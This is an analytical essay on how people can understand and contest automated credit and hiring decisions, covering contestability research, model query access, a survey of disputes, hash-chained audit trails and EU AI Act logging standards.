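*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* shows the appeal and limits of asking people for their opinions. The researchers interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. They used the answers, such as a distrust of contradictions and sales talk, to write instructions for ChatGPT. It then classified reviews and explained its verdicts in those terms. Finally, 166 people compared its explanations of six reviews with highlights showing which words had influenced another classifier's verdicts.

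The average ratings were 1.31 for understandability, 1.33 for satisfaction and 1.22 for trust, on a scale from −2 (the highlights were much better) to +2 (the written explanation was much better). But the scores for understandability and satisfaction had a correlation of about 0.99, so it is hardly possible to tell from the questionnaire whether people had understood an explanation or just liked it.

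The participants' comments were more informative. They wanted an explanation to account for the classifier's verdict and also to point to something in the review that made it look fake. From these comments the researchers drew two standards, which they proposed after the experiment and did not score:

- **Model-fit** is whether the explanation makes the system's procedure understandable and checkable.
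- **World-fit** is whether it connects the decision to evidence that people can recognise and assess.

One explanation, for instance, was that a review contradicted itself because the writer said they had bought the product as a Christmas present for a daughter and also as a birthday present for a son. A reader can find both statements in the review and object that parents sometimes buy the same thing twice. She can do both without knowing whether the contradiction influenced the classifier.

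A faithful explanation still fails model-fit if nobody can follow or check it. World-fit is a separate requirement. "Input 2 was above 0.7" might be faithful to a lender's model, but our applicant could not compare it with anything in her life. She could check "You missed two payments in March" against her bank statements, but that explanation is useless if the model ignores missed payments. Lender A's notice does well on both requirements because it states the rule and names two facts she can look up.

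*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* argues that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to make sense of a decision. The experiments with clinicians and borrowers support the claim that it isn't sufficient. But dropping faithfulness would be a mistake when someone has to act on the explanation. In the paper's study, ChatGPT was instructed to be convincing and to reason as users do, and nobody tested whether its explanations matched how it had classified the reviews. It also classified all six reviews correctly, so the study doesn't show how many people the same fluent style would have persuaded to accept a wrong classification.

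### A test for the two lenders' notices

The two lenders could test their EU notices in an afternoon. They would recruit 600 people who have recently applied for credit, including some who find official letters difficult, and divide them at random into three groups of 200. One group would read lender A's notice and another would read lender B's. The third would read the short American notice, which is the same at both lenders, and its answers would show what people assume when nobody tells them the rule. Everyone would keep the notice in view while answering.

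| Question | Right answer at A | Right answer at B |
|---|---|---|
| If she clears her debt but her credit history is still short, will this lender approve her? | Yes | No |
| If her history becomes long but her debt is still high, will it approve her? | Yes | No |
| If both change, will it approve her? | Yes | Yes |
| Her history was long all along and the lender recorded it as short. Her debt really is high. Would the correct entry have changed the decision? | Yes | No |
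| The lender refuses someone else, who has high debt and a long history. Does this follow the rule in the notice? | No | Yes |

The last question checks whether readers would catch a decision that breaks the lender's own rule. Readers may apply a rule without questioning it, so the test should also cover what evidence they would want before accepting that the rule is fair. Questions about how clear the notice was and how confident readers feel should come after these.

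The lenders should set the pass mark in advance, for example at 85% correct on each of the five questions for each notice. A notice fails if it scores lower on any question, even if its average is high. With 200 readers, a result of 85% has a margin of error of about five points. If all readers assumed that paying off a debt always helps, A's readers would all get the first question right without understanding the notice, and B's would all get it wrong. Lender A should therefore test its notice alongside one like B's, even if it never intends to send the second one.

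A notice also fails if its readers are more confident than readers of the American notice but no more accurate. The most worrying result is a reader of B's notice who calls it perfectly clear and is certain that clearing her debt will get her the loan.

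## Checking whether an explanation gives grounds to challenge a decision

Someone who answers every question about lender B's notice correctly knows why B refused our applicant, but not whether the refusal was right. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that work on algorithmic accountability has confused these two kinds of knowledge. An organisation explaining why it made a decision chooses what to disclose and treats the decision as final, but a person asking whether the decision was right needs something she can check for herself.

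Neither lender's notice shows how often people with high debt and a short credit history repay their loans, and the refusal was a mistake if most of them do.

### What would make the refusal wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, hold decision-makers to their own principles. A lender, they assume, wants to lend to people who will repay and to refuse people who won't. They compare three decisions, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal:

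normatively correct: d* = y

epistemically correct: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0

actual: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

Here y is 1 if the applicant would repay, x stands for the true facts about her, and p(x) is the true probability that someone with those facts repays. The lender sets the cut-off τ. It doesn't know p and doesn't always have the true facts, so it decides using the facts on file, x̃, and the model's estimate, p̂.

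Suppose each refusal score is the lender's estimate of the chance of default, so that 0.9 means a 10% chance of repayment. If 70% of people with both problems actually repay, refusing our applicant is epistemically incorrect. She might still be one of the 30% who default, in which case the refusal is normatively correct by luck, but the lender will never find out because it didn't lend to her.

A decision is contestable at either of the two upper levels in the table if it differs from the correct decision for that level. The two lower levels concern people whose data are similar to those of the person the decision is about.

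| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Overruling facts that the model neglected |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true facts did not warrant a refusal at the lender's own cut-off | Wrong input data; equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision for some set of facts close to hers | Counterfactuals or anchors that conflict with a sound intuition |
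| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some set of facts close to hers, even if the decision is right | LIME values that conflict with a sound intuition |

"Normative" refers only to the lender's own aims. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out objections to those aims, such as the objection that the cut-off is too strict, and objections that the training data reflect past discrimination.

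### Errors near the applicant's case

Many writers expect explanations to help people challenge decisions because an explanation can conflict with common sense. For example, a decision tree that Freiesleben and colleagues trained on 1,000 German loan records refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, which implies that asking for more money makes a person a safer borrower.

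This looks like an excellent reason to complain, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. The two decisions conflict with the intuitions that nearly identical people should get the same decision and that a larger request shouldn't improve anyone's chances. Such intuitions can be wrong. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, for example, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign. Even if both intuitions are right here, it follows only that the tree is wrong about one of the two requests. The mistake may be the approval of 1,382, in which case the tree was right to refuse 1,344.

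Errors of this kind are also very common. The researchers had let this tree grow without limit to illustrate a model that fits its training data too closely. It got about 68% of the test cases right, while approving everyone would have got about 70% right.

They make the argument precise with an invented model that has one input, x, between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment is x. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, and the cut-off is 0.5. The table shows three applicants, with the second value adjusted slightly to keep it clear of the cut-off.

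| x | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 could point to the one at 0.26 as a counterfactual and correctly infer that the model had made a mistake, but the mistake was approving the applicant at 0.26. At 0.60, LIME gives x a weight of −2, although a higher x really means a better borrower. The estimates around that point are wrong, but every decision within 0.1 of it is right.

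Their argument about anchors is less convincing. An anchor might conflict with a rule about good reasons, such as "ten years of punctual repayments is enough for a loan". Freiesleben and colleagues maintain that this, too, proves only that the model errs on a nearby case. But in their counterexample, the applicant's value is 0.55 and the rule covers only values below 0.5, so the rule doesn't apply to him. If the data are correct and a sound rule that covers an applicant requires approval, then refusing her is wrong, so no counterexample is possible.

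Their broader conclusion still holds, because the anchor adds nothing to that proof. The applicant already knew that the lender had refused her. She needs evidence that the rule is sound, which is hard to get because few such rules have no exceptions. For example, a high salary may not be enough for a loan if the applicant also has debts.

### Three kinds of evidence that should reverse a decision

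**Wrong input data** are the simplest grounds for a challenge. If both lenders recorded our applicant's debt as high when it is low, correcting the entry would get her the loan at A but not at B. The same is true of a wrongly recorded credit history. She should still have B correct the error, because she would then have only one problem left to fix.

To use this kind of evidence, she has to prove the true value and show that it changes the decision. A lender could reply that its model might be wrong about the corrected file, but that would cast doubt on the model it relies on. Finding the error is difficult in practice because people usually know only what they entered themselves, and a file can also contain duplicate entries or court records about somebody with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want lenders to show people their data and let them run a limited number of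 altered files through the model.

**Equally good models that disagree** about an applicant are evidence that her decision was partly arbitrary. Suppose a lender's development process could just as easily have produced any of 100 models, of which 60 would refuse her and 40 would approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 of the models get it wrong. A model drawn at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her:

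chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

The models must come from the same selection process, with the same data and standards, and differ only in choices such as the random starting point. Otherwise, an applicant could challenge the decision using a model the lender would never have considered. The lender should also draw the models without looking at the applicant's file.

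The bound can never exceed 50%, so it can't establish by itself that a refusal was probably wrong. It also doesn't reflect whether the lender's model agreed with the majority. If 90 of the models would approve her and the lender uses one of the ten that refuse, the bound is only 10%, although her complaint is much stronger than in the first case. A lender should therefore report the share of models that would have approved her. Even unanimous models could be wrong, since they learned from the same records.

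The disagreement between the two lenders' formulas would help our applicant's brother, whom only B refuses, but not our applicant, whom both refuse.

**Neglected overruling facts** are facts the model has no input for. Our applicant's credit history might be short only because she recently moved from another country, where she repaid loans for ten years. Both formulas could be right about people with high debt and short histories in general but wrong about people like her. A teacher who accuses a student of cheating would normally look at the student's drafts and notes, and Freiesleben and colleagues want automated decisions to be open to new evidence in the same way.

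They support this with a proof that a lender with ideal models makes no more mistakes, on average, when it takes extra facts into account. The proof counts all mistakes equally, so it applies only when the cut-off is 50%. A lender might instead approve people only if their chance of repaying is above 90%. If 100 applicants each have a 92% chance, it approves all of them and 8 default. If a new fact then splits them into 50 people with a 96% chance and 50 with an 88% chance, the lender refuses the second group, 44 of whom would have repaid, and 2 people in the first group default. Its mistakes rise from 8 to 46.

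The lender's decisions have still improved by its own standards. A 90% cut-off makes sense if one default is as bad as nine wrongful refusals, and with that weighting, its total for mistakes falls from 72 to 62. So the principle holds if mistakes are weighted as the lender weights them, but extra facts won't always help applicants.

Overruling facts are also the hardest evidence to use. Nobody can run the model on a fact it has no input for, so the applicant has to persuade a person that ten years of loan repayments abroad should change the result. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation, and think lenders should be most willing to listen when the model predicts poorly or its prediction for the case is uncertain. Some mistakes will remain impossible to correct. For example, an applicant who is going to win the lottery would repay, but she can't show that today.

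### Failures that a counterfactual can miss

Huang and Grote require less evidence. They distinguish a triggering standard, which is enough to start a review, from an overturn standard, which is enough to reverse the decision, and they define contestability by the triggering standard. On this view, the German borrower's odd counterfactual is useful because a model that favors larger requests gives a person good reason to look at his file, even though the counterfactual doesn't entitle him to the loan.

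Even by this standard, counterfactuals are unreliable, for reasons that vary with the kind of failure. In a discrimination case, "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" gives the applicant grounds for a complaint, even if an extra year of experience would also have got him the interview. But an employer that chooses which counterfactual to send will probably mention the experience.

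Checking each protected characteristic separately may not be enough either. An employer's model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Lender B's decision depends on debt and credit history in the same way. With n characteristics that each have one alternative, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to check, which is 31 for five characteristics.

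A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a man, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron often causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and people with it tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, your risk would not be high" shows him which pattern the model relied on. He has to know enough medicine to see that the pattern doesn't apply to him and to point to his thalassaemia, which Freiesleben and colleagues would call an overruling fact.

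Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. If a bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant, she might notice if it tells her that a ratio below some figure would have been enough and she knows hers is already lower. A counterfactual about her savings wouldn't reveal the mistake. The bank could find it more easily by showing her the whole record and asking whether it is right.

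### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote propose that people choose the counterfactuals themselves and test several on the model. Someone who suspects he was denied a job because of a personality test could ask whether the decision would have changed with a different test result, then with a different race, then with both. Huang and Grote also propose providing case workers, because a person may not realise which facts about himself matter.

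Stewart has worked out a similar proposal in more detail. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the model that made it. She could submit up to 50 altered applications and see the resulting scores. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old engineer called Maria scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The higher score wouldn't automatically get her the job, but the employer would have to justify the difference.

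Our applicant would need only three queries to learn either lender's rule: one with low debt, one with a long history and one with both. With twenty yes-or-no facts, there are 20 single changes and 190 pairs of changes, so 50 queries would cover all 20 single changes but only 30 of the pairs. At a lender that works like B, she could easily use all 50 without finding the pair that mattered. Stewart wants regulators to specify standard tests, which would run automatically for the most serious decisions, and wants funded services to help people with the rest.

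One objection is that people will use the queries to copy or game the model. Stewart replies that 50 queries are far too few to reconstruct a complex model, which is true, but they are more than enough for a simple one. If a score is a weighted sum of twenty inputs, one query per input reveals every weight. Lenders with the most interpretable models would therefore reveal the most about them, although they also have the least reason to hide how they score applicants.

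The real problem with gaming is that an applicant could learn which lie would get him a loan, and the lender can deal with that by verifying what he enters. Huang and Grote also worry that privileged people can more easily adjust to a model's criteria, so disclosure could widen existing inequalities. Another reason to limit repeated queries is that they may expose sensitive information about other people.

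Companies could also cheat by running a fairer model for test queries than for real applications. Stewart compares this to emissions fraud and proposes surprise tests by regulators, along with logs that would show any difference in treatment.

Honest compliance also costs money. A lender would have to train and check many models to find out how often they disagree, and pay staff to read the new evidence people send in. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that it may be doubtful whether a lender that can't support challenges should automate the decision at all. That argument is persuasive for mortgages but seems excessive for small decisions. Stewart's suggestion of fuller access where more is at stake is more practical.

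### A survey of 168 disputes

Stewart collected 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, most of them American, to find out whether access to evidence is associated with success. Stewart counted a dispute as a success if it ended in a settlement of at least $50,000, a favourable judgment or order, or a regulator's formal finding. The table covers the 120 disputes that had been resolved.

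| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Challengers with some access succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. In one of the successful cases, an American regulator could show from the pattern of results that a tutoring company's hiring software screened out applicants over 55, and the company settled for $365,000. Eric Loomis could not check his COMPAS score or compare himself with similar defendants, and he lost his challenge.

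The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference to whether a challenge succeeded. Among challengers with access, 34 of 36 who had received a detailed explanation succeeded, as did 33 of 35 who had received none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access failed.

Stewart warns that these figures don't show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, so the weakest never reach the sample. People who get access and find nothing may drop their claims, and a judge may be more willing to order disclosure in a case that already looks strong.

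Stewart's choice of cases adds to the problem. The survey included regulators' enforcement actions if they had produced consent decrees, formal findings or settlements above $50,000, which nearly amounts to requiring that they succeeded. Regulators can usually obtain evidence, so these cases were bound to strengthen the pattern. The sample also includes Amazon's internal audit of a hiring tool, in which no rejected applicant was challenging a decision.

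Stewart also coded every case alone. Stewart recoded 50 of them two weeks later and gave the same answer about access in 47, which shows consistency but not that anyone else would agree. The coding depended a good deal on judgement. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, and no access if their claims stayed general. A case could therefore be put in the "none" row because it was weak.

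The number of cases without access also varies. The success rate for these cases is 1 in 11 in the main results, 1 in 13 in the analysis of explanations, and 1 in 14 in the full list of cases. Stewart's discussion describes three failed cases, including one about LinkedIn's salary estimates, as having had access, but the list records all three as having none. The success rate is below 10% on every count, but it is based on very few cases.

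All six challenges that failed despite full access were claims against online platforms. Stewart attributes the failures to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and concludes that evidence doesn't help when the law doesn't recognise the claim. The conclusion is right, but it is doubtful that these cases support it. The Supreme Court did not decide the claims against Twitter or Google under Section 230. It rejected the claim against Twitter because the allegations did not amount to aiding terrorism, and sent the claim against Google back to be reconsidered in light of that ruling. A court that rejects a claim on its allegations also doesn't need to examine the algorithm, so it is questionable whether the challengers had full access.

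The survey therefore supports only the claim that access and success went together in the disputes that became visible. It doesn't show how many more refused borrowers would win if all of them could test the model. The argument for access doesn't depend on that number. If lender A has recorded our applicant's debt wrongly, she is entitled to the loan under A's own rule, but she won't know this unless she can see the entry.

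*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, examined 43 of these disputes, with a second researcher reviewing the coding of each case. It suggests that the outcome also depends on whether people can trace the harm to a particular institution, whether that institution has an easy alternative, and whether somebody has the power to enforce a result. British students forced the government to withdraw an exam-grading algorithm within the year, partly because the government could use teachers' assessments instead.

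When Idaho cut some people's disability benefits, they asked to see the formula behind the cuts, but the state called it a trade secret. They then argued that they had been denied a fair chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a commitment to replace the system. Stewart counts the case as a success with full access. According to Pi and colleagues, the state had not fully replaced the system by 2026.

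## Keeping an audit trail, and what it leaves unexplained

Our applicant can test a model on altered facts, or show that a lender had the wrong facts about her, only if the lender has kept both the facts and the model. Lenders replace models and change cut-offs, so by the time she complains, the system that refused her may no longer exist. An audit trail is a chronological record of the events and approvals in a system's life, kept so that any later change to the record can be detected. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a detailed design for language models, most of which would also suit the scoring models at our two lenders.

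### From the training run to the auditor

Developers first attach small programs, called emitters, to the tools they already use. When a training run saves a copy of the model, an emitter records the versions of the code and data, the training settings, the test results and a checksum, a short code that identifies the model file. Other emitters record each deployment, including the model version, the customers it served, and the prompt template, generation settings and safety filters that were active. Once the system is in use, they record requests, responses, shifts in the data and incidents.

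People add their own decisions to the same record. An approval might authorise a dataset or a release. A waiver lets a team depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. In an attestation, someone vouches for a fact, such as that the tests are complete. Each of these entries names the person responsible and includes their reasons, any conditions and links to supporting documents. According to Ojewale and colleagues, developers' existing tools track much of the technical history but often omit who approved a change and why.

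Those reasons are the part of the trail closest to a justification. The approval entry is also a natural place for a lender to record the models it rejected. But a committee can write down a reason that played no part in its decision, so an auditor should compare the entry with the test results the committee had at the time.

Each new entry goes at the end of the log. It contains the time, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and a code called a hash that helps reveal later changes. An auditor checks the hashes, then filters the entries by identifier to rebuild a timeline. She might find that a model went live two days before anybody approved it. She can also compare two releases or export the relevant entries as evidence. An organisation can automate some of these checks, for instance by requiring an approval entry before any entry that completes a deployment.

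Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that organisations could add such a trail to existing systems with little work. They leave it to later studies to find out how auditors and regulators would use the records and whether keeping them changes anyone's behaviour.

### Three entries in a hash chain

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The library uses a standard function called SHA-256 and computes

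hash of this entry = SHA-256(contents of this entry + hash of the previous entry)

The first entry has no previous hash, so the library uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. Every later hash depends on the one before it, which is why engineers call the result a hash chain.

A toy version shows how the check works. Each entry's hash is the remainder when 7 times the previous hash, plus the number in the entry, is divided by 97. The chain starts from 1 instead of "GENESIS".

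| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lender registers a dataset of 1,000 past loans | 1 | 37 |
| 2 | The credit committee approves the model for loans of up to £5,000 | 37 | 21 |
| 3 | Engineers deploy the model in 12 branches | 21 | 62 |

For the second entry, 7 × 37 + 5,000 = 5,259, which leaves a remainder of 21.

Suppose the model approves a £40,000 loan that goes bad, and a manager covers up the breach by changing the limit in the second entry to £50,000. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 37 + 50,000 = 50,259, which leaves a remainder of 13. The hash in the log is 21, so the check fails at the second entry. If the manager also replaces that 21 with 13, the check fails at the third entry, which still records 21 as the previous hash.

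The toy rule is easy to cheat. Changing the limit to £5,097 would go unnoticed, because that also gives 21. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same hash.

### What a valid chain can hide

A manager who controls the whole log can more simply recalculate every hash after the change. With 13 as the previous hash, the third entry's hash becomes 6. The chain 37, 13, 6 passes the check just as the original chain 37, 21, 62 did. He could also delete the third entry and leave 37, 21, which passes too. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has "altered or truncated" it, but that claim is too strong if the only copy is on the lender's own computers.

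The remedy is to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the lender can't change it. If a regulator or a timestamping service holds the number 62, neither the rebuilt chain nor the shortened one will match. Ojewale and colleagues include this as an option for organisations that want stronger protection, but it should be required for any log that someone might use against its owner. Each copy protects only the entries that came before it, so a lender that deposits a hash every evening could still rewrite that day's entries in the afternoon. A lender could also print the current hash on every refusal letter, which would give copies to the people most likely to need them.

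The credit committee can also digitally sign its own entries with a key that the manager doesn't have. He then can't change the limit without invalidating the signature, but he can still delete the latest entries, signed or not.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If a branch manager phones a colleague and tells them to refuse someone, and neither logs the call, the chain will still be valid. An auditor can find some gaps by comparing the log with records kept elsewhere. If the lender posted 500 refusal letters in March and the log contains 480 refusals, 20 are missing.

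A valid chain can also contain false entries. If a clerk entered our applicant's debt as high when it was low, the chain will preserve the mistake. That may help her, because the lender can't easily deny later that it used the wrong figure.

### The same refusal in two logs

Suppose both lenders log every decision and our applicant applied to both in the same minute. The table shows each lender's log entry, leaving out the entry number and hashes.

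| Field | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 16 November 2026, 10:15 | 16 November 2026, 10:15 |
| Event | Loan decision | Loan decision |
| Made by | Automated system | Automated system |
| Model identifier | A-1 | B-1 |
| High debt | 1 | 1 |
| Short history | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cut-off | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decision | Refuse | Refuse |

The entries differ only in the model identifier, and neither contains a reason for the score. An auditor could use them, with the rest of the trail, to confirm that each lender used a model it had approved and applied its cut-off correctly. Our applicant could check that the two facts about her were right. But neither she nor the auditor could tell from these entries that, without the debt, A would have lent to her and B would not.

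A lender could also store an explanation in the entry. This would usefully stop the lender from changing its explanation later, but it wouldn't make the explanation more informative. Adding SHAP values, for example, would put the same two figures of 0.4 in both entries.

### Running the decision again

The model identifier becomes useful if it leads to a stored copy of the model. An investigator can take each lender's model from storage, enter the facts from the log and check that the score is still 0.9. She then changes high debt from 1 to 0 and runs the model again:

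Lender A: 0.1 + 0.8 × 0 × 1 = 0.1, lend

Lender B: 0.1 + 0.8 × max(0, 1) = 0.9, refuse

She now has a counterfactual explanation for each refusal, which she got by running the model that made the decision, or at least the one the lender says made it. She used the log only to identify which model to run and on which inputs.

For this to work, the lender must have kept the exact model. A retrained version with the same name might give a different answer, so the investigator should compare the file's checksum with the one in the training record. She also needs the full inputs and the settings in force that day. At our lenders, those settings include the cut-off and the rule for when an amount owed counts as "high debt". If lender A has since raised its threshold for high debt from £8,000 to £10,000, the old model run with the new rule could approve someone the lender refused.

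The full inputs may be missing because of a sensible concern for privacy. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging as little personal information as possible. For requests to a running model, their library stores a hash of the request and, optionally, a short preview that the organisation can blank out. An investigator could use the hash to confirm that a copy of our applicant's file matches the original, but not to rebuild the file. The researchers expect organisations to keep the details in a separate log with stricter access. If a lender deletes those details before the deadline for complaints, the chain will still be valid, but the lender won't be able to rerun the decision.

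The output also has to be repeatable. Both lenders' formulas give repeatable outputs, but the fourth lender's language model doesn't, so an investigator would have to compare many runs with and without the debt. To reproduce the original answer exactly, she would need the prompt, any documents the system fetched, the generation settings and the random choices originally made. Even then, small differences between computers could change the result.

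Reproducing the original score doesn't prove that the lender supplied the formula it used. Both formulas give our applicant 0.9, so lender B could hand over A's formula, pass this check and make it appear that clearing her debt would have been enough. A checksum of the formula, deposited outside the lender before the dispute, would make the swap harder. The investigator should also rerun a sample of other past decisions. If the sample includes anyone B refused for high debt alone, the swap would show, because A's formula gives that person 0.1. Another check is a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output.

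### Why the order of events is not enough

The main limit of an audit trail, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, is that it provides traceability "but not causal explanation". It can establish the order of events, but people still have to work out whether one caused another and who was responsible.

One of their two invented examples concerns a bank whose chatbot, BankGPT, answers customers' questions about mortgages. A customer follows its advice, then learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage doesn't suit their income and risk profile. Without an audit trail, the bank would have to use emails, configuration files and people's memories to work out which version of the chatbot was running. With one, staff can look up the version, its training data, its prompt template, the customers who had access to it and the person who approved its release. They still have to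 analyse the conversation logs and interview colleagues to find out why this customer got bad advice.

The other example is a hospital group whose software drafts notes after appointments. Several months after introducing it, staff notice that some patients with abnormal test results have received follow-up care late, often after a doctor used the software. The trail might show that the delays began the week somebody changed the template for follow-up plans. This would be a good lead, but the delays could have another cause, such as two nurses leaving that week. To test the template, investigators could run the old and new versions on the same appointments and see whether the new one leaves out more follow-up instructions. They would also have to check whether the doctors had corrected the drafts, a step that Ojewale and colleagues leave to a review of patients' charts.

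### A flight recorder for robots

The idea of recording a machine's decisions for later investigation predates current language models. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously record what the machine sensed and relevant data about its internal state. The name uses "black box" in the aviation sense, for a device meant to make a machine less opaque.

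*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, a 2017 paper on robot ethics, took up the proposal and claimed that if the recorder captured the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident, an investigator could "discover exactly why" it had made the wrong decision. This is plausible for a robot that applies written rules one after another, but for a large neural network, the same recording would be a very long list of numbers that nobody can read. Even for our lenders' short formulas, the recorded values are not enough. At A, the intermediate value D·H is 1 for our applicant, and at B, max(D, H) is also 1, so an investigator who saw only the values could not tell the lenders apart. She would also need to know which operation produced each value.

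The draft technical standard that followed, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), is more modest. It specifies records for the robot's movements, sensors, battery and speech, with an optional field for a decision and the reason for it. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Each record has a non-cryptographic checksum, which can catch accidental damage but offers little protection against deliberate forgery.

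That may be adequate for accident investigators whose aim is to prevent the next accident. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) explains that people may use information from major aviation investigations only to improve safety, not to punish anyone or support legal claims. A refused applicant wants to use the lender's records against the lender, which gives the lender a stronger motive to alter them than an airline has. She may also not complain for months, and by then a recorder that overwrites itself would have erased the record of her case.

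*Robot Accident Investigation* includes an invented case in which investigators need more than the recorder to explain an accident. An elderly woman called Rose falls in her kitchen, and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The recorder contains no entry for the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub linking the sensors in her home, that its own sensors were producing bad data, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. A cleaner tells the investigators that she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, and they conclude that this had almost certainly damaged its sensors.

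They then link the facts using a counterfactual test, checking whether a later event would have happened without an earlier one. The test needs care here for the same reason as at lender B. Even with undamaged sensors, the robot couldn't have sent an alarm without its connection. An investigator who considered only what would have happened without the damage might therefore wrongly dismiss it as a cause. Rose's next robot would then have a better connection, but its sensors would still be vulnerable to the same damage.

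### Article 12 and the logging standards

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, lists three purposes for these logs: to help identify risks and major changes to the system, to help its provider monitor it after sale, and to help the organisation using it monitor its operation. The list does not include explaining a decision to the person it affects, which is a separate duty under Article 86.

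The Act specifies the minimum contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit scoring. The logging duty was postponed along with the other high-risk rules and will apply to credit assessment from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

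Technical standards are meant to fill in the details, and firms that follow a standard the EU has formally cited can presume that they comply with the corresponding part of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that the first standard supporting the Act was out, but it covers quality management. Two others, one international and one European, cover logging. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. The European standard builds on the international one and relates it to the Act. It is scheduled for publication on 30 May 2027, which would leave lenders about six months to adopt it.

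The European draft, part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), defines traceability narrowly. For Article 12, the logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system was working as the version placed on the market and that it stayed within its intended purpose. Both our lenders could pass this test with the entries in the table and a good record of their versions, even if their formulas were secret and nobody at either firm understood them.

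The draft is more demanding in other respects. It counts interference with fundamental rights as a harm. Providers must keep the logs for a foreseeable, irreversible harm until people can identify the harm and trace its source. The draft also counts it as an event when an expected change doesn't happen. A lender could therefore log that an officer hadn't reviewed a refusal by the Friday deadline, which would close some of the gaps that a hash chain can't reveal.

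ISO/IEC's international draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), bases the choice of which events an organisation logs on risk. It accepts that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log" until a system is running. This is honest, but awkward for the first people a system harms, because developers may learn from their cases what they should have been recording. The draft mentions helping users obtain redress as one possible aim of logging.

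According to VDE's summary, much of the information the international draft requires is about errors, such as error codes, failed operations and attempts to recover. The refusal of our applicant would not count as an error, because both systems did what their developers built them to do. The draft also lists users' requests and their outcomes as triggers for logging, so a lender that follows it could still have a record of her case. She might not be able to see it, because outsiders may have access only if they have permission and can guarantee to store the logs securely and delete them afterwards. Those conditions are easier for a regulator to meet than for a private individual.

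### When another firm has the evidence

Our two lenders run their own models, but many organisations buy theirs. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes an automated decision as the product of a chain of models, data sources, software and people, often controlled by different companies. The organisation that must explain the decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. Firms commonly log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved or the thresholds that shaped the result. Suppliers also update and replace the models they host, so a system a firm tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

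The SCHUFA ruling and the Consumer Credit Directive help to settle who owes a borrower the explanation, but they don't ensure that the lender has a copy of the model. If the supplier has deleted the version that scored our applicant, the lender can describe how the system generally works but can't run her file again.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies link their audit trails without sharing everything in them. A supplier would publish a signed reference to an entry in its log, along with a few harmless details such as the model version and the hash of the model file. If the fourth lender stored that reference with the record of our applicant's refusal, an auditor could later confirm which version the supplier had been running without the supplier having to reveal its weights or training data.

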